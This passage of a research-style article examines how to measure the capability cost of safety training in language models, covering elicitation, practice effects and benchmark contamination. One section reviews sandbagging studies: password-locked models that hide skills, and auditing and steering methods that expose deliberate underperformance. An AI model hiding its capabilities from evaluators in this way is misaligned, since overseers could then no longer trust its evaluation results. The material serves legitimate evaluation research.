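Testing the model throughout training produced a curve of capability against reward, while the other studies compared only the model before and after training. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and for translation from French kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so the marginal effect of training changed sign. With the same model and data, a study could therefore report an alignment bonus on common sense if it stopped after a few rounds, or an alignment tax if it continued.

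Lin and colleagues then compared ways of limiting the damage:

- stopping early
- penalising changes to the parameters
- confining the changes to small add-on matrices
- training the model to stay close to its earlier outputs
- replaying pretraining data.

The methods reduced the losses but generally gave up some reward. Replay had worked well for OpenAI but worked less well here. Even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, it beat the team's preferred method only on reading comprehension.

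The preferred method was model averaging, which needs no further training. It takes the parameters before RLHF, θ₀, and after it, θ, and mixes them:

θ(average) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

The averaged model is the earlier model when α is 0 and the RLHF model when α is 1. Over a range of values, averaging offered a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the parameters, and report that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment.

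A refined version splits the network into three blocks of layers and gives each its own α. The team tried it on Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that other developers had tuned with direct preference optimisation. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, while its common sense score barely changed. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a test of open-ended answers also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

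The 1.4-point gain on reading may not all be recovery of capability lost to RLHF, because averaging can improve a model by itself. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two sets of parameters relying on partly different features of the text, which are less likely to fail together. When they averaged only the lowest third of the layers, benchmark scores and reward both rose, and merely undoing the effects of RLHF wouldn't be expected to raise the reward. Averaging two instruction-tuned models that had never had RLHF would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to recovering lost capability.

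A failed training run can also be mistaken for a loss of capability caused by alignment. Some of the team's PPO runs collapsed, and the model suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. The team tuned the settings at length, ran three random seeds and kept the best model.

Of the five comparisons, this one comes nearest to the strict capability cost. It estimates the effect of adding RLHF on helpful and harmless preferences to a model that can already follow instructions. It lacks an arm that gives the same starting model the same amount of RLHF on the helpful preferences only. Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of preference separately, so the data would have allowed such an arm.

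### Could the cost be negative?

Some researchers argue that "tax" is the wrong word because the training improves models overall. Their best evidence comes from how the models perform in use. OpenAI's contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Bai and colleagues see little reason to deploy a model without such training.

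A stronger version of the argument is that safety and helpfulness depend on the same abilities. A model that has learned to work out what people want, and to notice when a request would harm someone, might be both safer and more helpful. If so, developers would adopt safety training out of self-interest. Some economists think something similar about regulation, that certain rules raise the productivity of the firms that obey them.

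The best reply to the optimists is that a developer who skips safety training can still train for helpfulness, so the baseline doesn't have to be a raw model. InstructGPT suggests that the gain comes from helpfulness training, since contractors strongly preferred it although it had no harmlessness training. OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, but any developer can use RLHF to reward only helpful answers, so the technique's contribution cancels out of the comparison. The strict cost can be negative only if the safety content itself teaches the model something useful.

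Safety training could still have a negative capability cost, but the popular evidence for one concerns post-training as a whole. Bai and colleagues' judges got slightly worse at recognising helpful replies as the weight on harmlessness grew, which suggests a positive cost, though a small one in the largest judge.

Training for one preference can also improve some answers and worsen others. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT became more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but it also started to hedge on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI suspects that its instruction to the contractors partly caused this hedging. Whether such training counts as a gain or a loss therefore depends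 on how many easy questions are in the test.

### Newer models and the current reading

The difference in scores between a base model and its assistant is harder to interpret now than it was in 2022, because many developers have since added reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which can raise scores by itself. If an assistant trained this way matches or outscores its base model, that is even weaker evidence than the GPT-4 averages were that safety training does not reduce capability.

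Olmo 3's open pipeline lets outsiders test the model at successive stages of its training, so they can attribute a change in score to supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. Each stage still mixes safety examples with other data, so isolating their effect requires rerunning the stage without them, which takes the training data and a lot of computing power.

*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies from 2018 to 2026, calculates no pooled effect and avoids comparing numbers across papers whose test procedures differ enough to change the estimand. By that standard, averaging the five results here into a typical alignment tax would be unjustified. The survey also cites a 2026 preprint on 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separate the best models well. A base model and the assistant trained from it can tie on such a benchmark even if their capabilities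 differ. Another source it cites is Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

| Study | Contrast | Result | Main confounder left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Same model with and without an alignment prompt | Coding: small models lose, 13B and 52B gain; small loss on Lambada at all sizes | Question format changes with the prompt |
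| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | GPT-3 and InstructGPT, 175B, with examples | SQuADv2: 17.8 points lower after PPO, level after mixing in pretraining data | General preference training, with no harmlessness part |
| Bai and colleagues | Raw models and helpful-and-harmless models | Small models lose; 13B and 52B gain without examples and tie with them | Helpfulness training |
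| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Base model and RLHF model on 28 exams | 73.7% and 74.0% | All other post-training |
| Lin and colleagues | Instruction-tuned 3B model before and after RLHF | Reading and translation fall as reward rises; common sense rises, then falls | Helpfulness preferences and the extra fine-tuning itself |

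## Is a missing capability lost or only harder to draw out?

Luck and leaked answers aside, a benchmark score is a lower bound on capability, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with a better prompt. For example, InstructGPT's deficit on the DROP reading test mostly disappeared once the prompt included worked examples. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release.

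*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. It is therefore hard to show that a capability is absent, because a prompt that works may exist but be hard to find.

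### How unequal elicitation biases the estimate

Suppose each model's score is its true capability minus a shortfall *e*, the points it loses to imperfect elicitation. Let *e*₀ be the shortfall of the model without safety training and *e*₁ the shortfall of the model with it. Then

measured cost = true cost + (*e*₁ − *e*₀)

If elicitation understates both models' capabilities by the same amount, the errors cancel when the models are compared. Otherwise, the estimated loss from safety training is too large when capabilities are harder to elicit from the safety-trained model, and too small when they are harder to elicit from the baseline. In the latter case, a real loss can look like a gain.

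Errors in both directions appear in the results of Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They took base models, tested them with and without worked examples in the prompt, and compared them with versions that they had instruction-tuned themselves:

| Model and test | Base, question only | Base, with examples | Instruction-tuned, question only |
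|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama-2 13B, SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 9.1 | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2 13B, SocialIQA (social situations) | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama-2 13B, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 29.7 | 62.3 | 1.9 |

Instruction tuning raised Llama-2 13B's score on school mathematics by 50 points or lowered it by 7, depending on whether the base model was given examples. The large gain on SNLI instead came from tuning data that included SNLI's training questions.

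Mistral's result shows the opposite bias. Its tuned version scored far below its base model even when the base model saw only the question. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that tuned Mistral tended to add unnecessary text. On multiple-choice questions, it sometimes printed every option with an emoji beside its choice, which interfered with the marking. They had also tuned a second copy of Mistral to write its own worked examples before answering, and that copy scored 53.3 on GSM8K. So the 1.9 probably reflects how the model wrote its answers rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. A prompt designed for base models can lower a tuned model's score in a similar way. If the prompt is a list of solved questions with no chat markers, the tuned model may comment on the list or write a paragraph where the marking program expects a letter.

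### Do tuned models keep their base models' abilities?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes existing ones easier to use. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. They trained the main instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks. The evaluation covered 21 tests, including translation, reading comprehension and logical deduction. Some of the tests were of a kind that did not appear in the tuning data.

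The tuned models' scores correlated significantly across tasks with their base models' scores with examples in the prompt. On the six tests from task families outside the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve from examples.

The team then checked whether the pattern depended on easy prompts. They rewrote the SocialIQA prompt in six increasingly wordy versions, and the correlation held. They also translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, which lowered every model's score to about 33%, the score for guessing. This is weak support for the correlation, because models that are all guessing will score about the same whatever their abilities. Replacing informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1" lowered the scores of both kinds of model.

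We can learn little about the size of a capability loss from a correlation, though. If tuning lowered the score on every task by ten points, the tasks would keep the same ranking and the rank correlation would be perfect. None of the tuning in the study was safety training, either. The study does support using a well-prompted base model as a rough guide to which tasks a tuned model should be able to do. If the base model solves a task when given examples and the tuned model fails it, the tester should suspect poor elicitation before concluding that training destroyed the skill.

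### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

When an ordinary model scores poorly, nobody knows how much better it could do. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training a model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so an elicitation method succeeds if it reaches that score without the password.

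They locked models on coding, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored performance in others too, which is good evidence that it was not simply teaching the missing material.

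The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often performed well below their own hidden capability, no matter how many demonstrations were used.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The model attempted problems, a program marked the answers, and training reinforced the successes. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining bugs. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that solved almost no problems, because the locked model then produced hardly any successes to reinforce. A tester who tried only reinforcement learning could have wrongly concluded that the mathematical skill was gone.

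Locks added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow, so the team trained small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock present from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a harder test, in which one team prepared models and another had to work out which were deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Demonstrations from other tasks didn't work, though they had in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

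A later comparison of elicitation methods, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), suggests that fine-tuning isn't the only way to recover a hidden capability. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights. On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores. The method failed against one other kind of suppression. Hofstätter and colleagues had earlier found that steering a model's internal activity didn't work, so a finding that a skill can't be recovered may only reflect the limits of the methods available at the time.

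In all these experiments, someone hid the skills deliberately and cleanly. Safety training isn't meant to hide arithmetic, and any damage it does is likely to be messier. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that it may take many more examples to bring out an ability the model was never specifically trained to show, which makes their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation.

### The relearning-speed test

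Accidental losses can also be quick to reverse. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the second half. The retrained model scored nearly 100% just after the collapse and still reached 96% at the end of the new training.

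When a safety-trained model does badly on some skill, researchers can test whether the skill is lost by fine-tuning the model lightly on a few examples and doing the same to a comparable model that never had the skill. If the safety-trained model recovers after 20 examples and the other model needs 5,000, safety training suppressed the skill rather than erasing it.

A few examples can't carry much information, and neither can a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which is far too little to store a skill like algebra, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

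Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, put this reasoning into a formula. For *n* training examples, they define

EDL = Σ (ℓ*ᵢ* − L)

where ℓ*ᵢ* is the model's error on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and L is its average error on fresh examples once training has finished. The sum measures how much generally useful information the model took in. When the model already has several candidate skills, one example can be enough to show which of them the task calls for. A skill made up of many separate pieces has to be taught piece by piece, and the amount learned per example can rise until the training data have covered most of the pieces. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the skill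 is already there.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the relearning test against models whose training he controlled. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people. In some copies, he then suppressed the facts in the upper layers while keeping the lower layers, which still encoded them, frozen. Other copies never learned those facts. Under ordinary questioning, the two groups looked almost the same.

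Kaleem then fine-tuned each model on half of the people and measured the improvement on the rest. If you pick one person at random for a suppressed model and another for a never-taught model, the suppressed model improves more 65% to 80% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a useless test. The relearning test therefore works, but it is noisy for any single fact, so it needs many facts.

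### When the inference fails

Fast improvement can come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has to write "The answer is X" instead of just "X". The model learns the phrase almost at once, and the resulting drop in error looks like a recovered skill. They recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The retraining examples can also reveal the test answers. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by testing on different people from those in the retraining examples, and *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) avoids it by retraining on paragraphs that cover a topic without directly answering the test questions. This is harder for a general skill such as algebra, where practice on one problem helps with the next. A suitable novice is also hard to find, because any model of similar size and quality has already been trained on plenty of algebra.

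The helpful-only model is a more practical comparison for measuring a capability cost. Both models get the same light fine-tuning, and the helpful-only model's improvement shows how much any model gains from it. In the earlier invented example, where better elicitation halved the two-point gap, the recovered point was suppressed skill. The other point may be a real loss or skill that this elicitation failed to reach.

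Slow recovery doesn't prove that a skill is gone. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, retrained models that had been made to forget a category of image and compared them with models that had never seen it. The models that had forgotten recovered less than the others on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Training can evidently make relearning harder, though the result depends heavily on the data.

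Relearning one skill can also destroy others. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one method's models regained the forgotten material within four or five passes through the retraining data, but their accuracy on everything they were supposed to keep was 0%. A relearning test should therefore also report results for other skills.

A missing capability doesn't always fit neatly into "suppressed" or "erased." Kaleem took models that had been through a standard unlearning method and used simple classifiers to look for the unlearned facts in their internal activity. The classifiers found no more than they did in a model that was never taught the facts, yet the unlearned models relearned them faster. Something useful remained, but it might not have been enough to answer a question without retraining.

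The answer may also depend on how long training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other rules but could still interpret them, and they lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time before the models stopped producing the rules but quadrupled the time before they could no longer interpret them. The researchers saw a similar gap between the two losses in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. A short round of safety training might therefore suppress a skill without removing it, while a much longer round would erode the skill itself.

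### An equal-elicitation rule

Testers can remove much of the bias by giving every model in the comparison the same elicitation budget and reporting the best result each one achieves. The budget should cover four things:

- the number of prompts tried, including some written for each kind of model
- the number of worked examples available
- the number of fine-tuning examples and steps, if any, with the same number of attempts at choosing the learning rate
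- the computing power each model may use to answer, including repeated attempts.

Every model should get every prompt. If a base model gets only chat prompts, or an assistant gets only lists of solved questions, that model is at a disadvantage even if the budgets are equal. Any fine-tuning should use the same algorithm for both models, because Donoway and colleagues show that how much a model learns from given data depends on the algorithm. Fine-tuning both models on the test task can remove refusals, which need separate treatment.

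The tester should choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise, trying more prompts raises the score by luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. If the other model gets only one prompt, this error alone will create an average difference of about 3 points between the models.

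Equal effort isn't always the right standard. Ten prompts may be enough for an assistant that understands plain instructions but too few for a base model that needs a carefully built document. Under a best-effort standard, testers keep working on each model until its score stops rising. This standard suits measuring the loss in latent capability, since an attacker won't stop at an agreed budget. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches: prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the particular ability being tested. The first is convenient because testers can use one model for many tests.

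But nobody can be sure that best effort has reached a model's limit, and testers can easily put more effort into one model than the other. They usually know more about prompting a released assistant than its unreleased counterpart. A team that hopes to find no capability cost also has a reason to work harder on the safety-trained model. Equal effort is the better default for estimating the capability cost because other people can check it, and results under a stated budget show what a user with similar resources would get.

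Where resources allow, testers should measure both models at several budgets and plot score against budget. If the gap closes as the budget grows, the skill was mostly suppressed, though users of the safety-trained model still need a larger budget to get the same score. A gap that persists after both curves have levelled off is better evidence of a real loss. If either curve is still rising at the largest budget, the measured gap applies only to the budgets tested.

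## How do test format, practice and leaked questions distort the comparison?

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when they get equal elicitation budgets. One may have been trained largely on the same type of question, or its training data may have included the test questions themselves. A model can also score lower because of how it formats its answers, as the instruction-tuned Mistral did.

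### Question format and answer extraction

In a cloze test, the prompt gives a multiple-choice question without its options, and the model is scored on the probability it assigns to each answer. When the prompt lists lettered options instead, a model can do badly on questions it could otherwise answer, because matching a letter to an option is a separate skill. Post-training often includes practice at this matching, so listing the options can favour an assistant over its base model.

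Chat templates, the markers around each turn, cause a similar problem for many base models, which have rarely seen them.

A program then has to find the answer in the model's reply. For GSM8K, a widely used testing package takes the last number in the reply. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) raised the package's default limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the default cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning. The researchers also had people read the badly formatted answers of several models, which made little difference to the findings. Safety training could make errors in finding the answer more common. If a model works out a drug dose correctly and then adds the phone number of a poison centre, a program that takes the last number will mark the answer wrong.

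An apparent gain in ability can come almost entirely from format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, instruction-tuned a 770-million-parameter version of the language model T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. On the test tasks that required one of a few permitted labels, the untuned model gave a permitted label 27% of the time and the right answer 12.78% of the time. After training on one example of each training task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and the right answer 43% of the time, close to the 42.6% expected from guessing randomly among the permitted labels.

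The score on a test like this is a product:

score = share of answers in a valid format × accuracy among those answers

Dividing each model's score by the share of its answers that were in a valid format gives an accuracy of about 47% for the untuned model and 44% for the tuned one. The comparison is rough because the two models gave valid answers to different questions, but it suggests that tuning taught the model little beyond how to format its answers.

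Kung and Peng also tried constrained decoding, which forces the model to choose a permitted label. This raised the score of T0, another instruction-tuned model, from 34.0% to 51.3%, while a rival model's score rose only from 44.3% to 47.1%. T0 went from scoring well below the rival to scoring above it, though neither model had been trained further.

Current assistants follow formats much better than these models did, but a safety study can still report each model's share of valid answers beside its score, and use constrained decoding or human markers for the invalid ones. If safety training lowers the share of valid answers but not the accuracy among them, the model has probably kept the skill.

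When a model works as an agent, the equivalent of the question format is the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores on this benchmark of faults in real software projects rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Comparing a score from before safety training on the old setup with a score from after training on the new one could therefore hide a real capability cost.

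### Practice at the test task

Test-task training is training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, but not on the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) does not treat it as cheating. The paper compares it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers didn't ban the practice.

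Some developers mix instructions and answers into pretraining data or rewrite web text as questions. Others choose the pretraining mixture that does best on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to find more documents like the top-ranked ones. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so a search for copied questions would miss this kind of data selection.

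Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice matters by comparing 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MMLU, and fitted this equation to the scores on each:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing power used in its pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point below which models do no better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises above that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to report training practices of this kind, and 0 for earlier ones. Random error is ε. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power.

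That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap on MMLU stayed that small when they searched for the best learning rate for only the newer models.

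The newer models might instead have memorised leaked questions. To check, the researchers rewrote two benchmarks that normally use cloze marking, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), to use lettered options. Newer models had no significant advantage in the original format but led by 11 to 12 points in the new one. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with lettered options is the better explanation. Switching MMLU from lettered options to cloze marking also removed the newer models' lead on that benchmark.

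| Test | Gap between newer and older models (points) | Gap after the same task tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

In another experiment, the researchers created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning older models on the task data. The tuned models differed from the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, each gap shrank to 0.6 points. This is the best evidence for the method because the researchers knew that practice had caused the original gaps.

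### Direct and indirect effects

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate how much of the newer models' advantage comes from practice. Their causal graph has arrows from a model's date, N, to its computing power, C, and to its amount of practice, T. Computing power can also affect practice, and all three affect accuracy, A. The indirect effect of being newer runs through practice (N → T → A). The direct effect (N → A) covers any other advantage of newer models at the same computing power, such as a better architecture. Splitting an effect in this way is called mediation analysis.

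Nobody outside the developers can observe T. But fine-tuning every model on the same data should give them all the same value of T, which the researchers call *t*. In simplified form,

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + ε

where f(C) is the contribution of computing power and γ is the value of practice. After tuning, every model has the same γ*t*, so any remaining gap between newer and older models with equal computing power is ψ, the direct effect. The change in the gap gives the indirect effect.

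On MMLU, the indirect effect was 7.1 points and the direct effect was −0.4. On GSM8K, they were 16.8 and 0.0. But the direct effect on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so newer models could still be several points better or worse on that test for reasons other than practice.

### Giving both models the same practice

The same method can help to estimate a capability cost. The invented assistant described earlier outscored its base model by 3 points because safety training lowered its score by 4 and the rest of post-training raised it by 7. If those 7 points came from practice at the test task, fine-tuning both models on the same task data until further practice makes no difference would remove that advantage, and the assistant would score 4 points below its base model.

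The tuning data should contain the same kind of task as the benchmark but none of its questions, and both models need the same tuning budget. Tuning corrects only for differences in practice, so a helpful-only model remains the better baseline. That model should already have had nearly the same practice as the assistant. If tuning changes the comparison between them a lot, their training probably differed in more than safety.

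Comparing assistants from different developers doesn't avoid the problem. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored 6.3 points higher on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K than older ones at equal computing power. After both groups received the same task tuning, the MMLU lead fell to 0.1 points.

The method assumes saturation, meaning that practice stops helping after a certain amount and the tuning is long enough for every model to reach that point. Otherwise, the model that started with more practice keeps part of its lead. The assumption can fail when the tuning questions differ in format from the test questions. On MMLU Pro, where questions have ten options, tuning on data that mostly had four closed a third of the gap. When the test questions were cut to four options, tuning closed two thirds of it. A tester can check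 for saturation by doubling the tuning data and seeing whether either score changes.

Another assumption is that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as practice during it. The researchers tested this by training a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their accuracy and the computing power used to train them. On GSM8K, the classifier was right 74% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 task examples, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds of practice appear to affect scores similarly, though they may still differ in other ways.

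A more serious objection is that the tuning may repair the damage the tester wants to measure. If safety training had weakened a model's arithmetic, tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems might restore it. Both models would then score the same and the tester would report no loss, even though customers would still be using the weaker, untuned model. The objection also applies to the original GSM8K result, since that much tuning could have taught the older models mathematics they had never known. It applies less to MMLU, where the cloze results suggest that the older models already had the knowledge and lacked only practice with the format.

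The adjusted figure therefore measures only the capability still missing after both models have had thorough practice. That is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune the model for its own work. Anyone who will use the model as released needs the unadjusted comparison with a helpful-only model.

A tester could measure how much lost ability the tuning restores by deliberately damaging a third copy of the model, for example by training it to make arithmetic mistakes, and then tuning it the same way. If the damage no longer shows in the score, the method can't detect that kind of loss. Tuning on fewer examples may also help, because a few hundred examples can teach a format more easily than they can teach algebra.

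Task tuning also takes a lot of computing time. In the 56-model study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 for testing. In the first version of the same paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) warned that suitable data may be costly or unavailable for many tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers an alternative that needs no separate training set. The model trains on one example from the benchmark and then practises on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning before the final test. This made the rankings of models on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely. But a ranking stays the same if every model loses five points, so agreement between rankings doesn't show that the method measures the size of a capability cost correctly.

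### When leaked questions cancel out and when they don't

Contamination can bias the comparison even when both models have had equal practice. Let *b*₀ be the number of points that leaked questions add to the score of the model without safety training, and *b*₁ the number they add to the score of the model with it. Then

measured cost = true cost + (*b*₀ − *b*₁)

Leaks in pretraining affect both models, so their effects largely cancel. If the questions leaked during post-training and the baseline is the base model, *b*₁ is larger and the estimated capability loss is too low. If safety training makes a model less likely to recite what it has memorised, as training it not to reproduce copyrighted text might, *b*₁ is smaller and the estimated loss is too high.

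Comparing public questions with fresh ones can reveal the problem. Take an invented model that safety training appears to have damaged badly:

| | Public questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80 | 65 |
| After safety training | 74 | 64 |
| Fall | 6 | 1 |

Safety training seems to lower scores by 6 points on the public questions, but it lowers them by only 1 point on questions the model can't have seen. The other 5 points are probably lost because the model recites fewer memorized answers. The unseen questions may be harder, but this doesn't bias the estimate as long as the extra difficulty lowers scores by the same number of points before and after safety training. Subtracting one drop from the other is a form of difference-in-differences.

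Suppose scores on public questions rose from 70 to 74 while scores on fresh questions fell from 65 to 62. A developer who tested only on public questions would report a 4-point gain, even though the model had become 3 points worse on fresh ones.

Some post-training data contain leaks. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's assistant included exact copies of 70% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) searched the tuning data of two early chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of benchmark tasks. They found 33 examples of the RTE task in Vicuna's data, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on RTE than LLaMA, the model it came from. Vicuna also gained 10.3% on StrategyQA, for which they found no examples, so the RTE examples may not explain all of its gain on RTE.

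Shared leaks don't always cancel out either. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small base models on 25 billion tokens of text. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP (a test of short Python programs) to the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated version's score jumped, then fell almost to the clean version's level as training continued.

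They then gave both copies the same post-training, with no leaked questions in it. The contaminated copy again scored higher, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4. So the same leak can add almost nothing to a base model's score but several points to the score of the assistant trained from it. The leak's effect is more likely to cancel out of a comparison if both models have had the same post-training, which is another reason to use a helpful-only baseline.

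After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they were also slightly ahead on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so part of the advantage was real skill. The experiment's post-training was practice on mathematics and code, so safety training might not bring leaked answers back in the same way.

Searching a finished model for signs of contamination is unlikely to establish whether it trained on leaked test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which leaks during supervised fine-tuning raised benchmark scores and could at first be detected. Further reinforcement learning made every detection method less accurate, and the leak became harder to detect as this training continued. Testers who find no trace of a leak in an assistant should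 still test it on new questions.

### How to build a fresh test

A fresh test is useful only if it measures the same skill at about the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built one for GSM8K, called GSM1k. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps, without using a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if their answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The project cost about $180,000.

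The researchers checked in several ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

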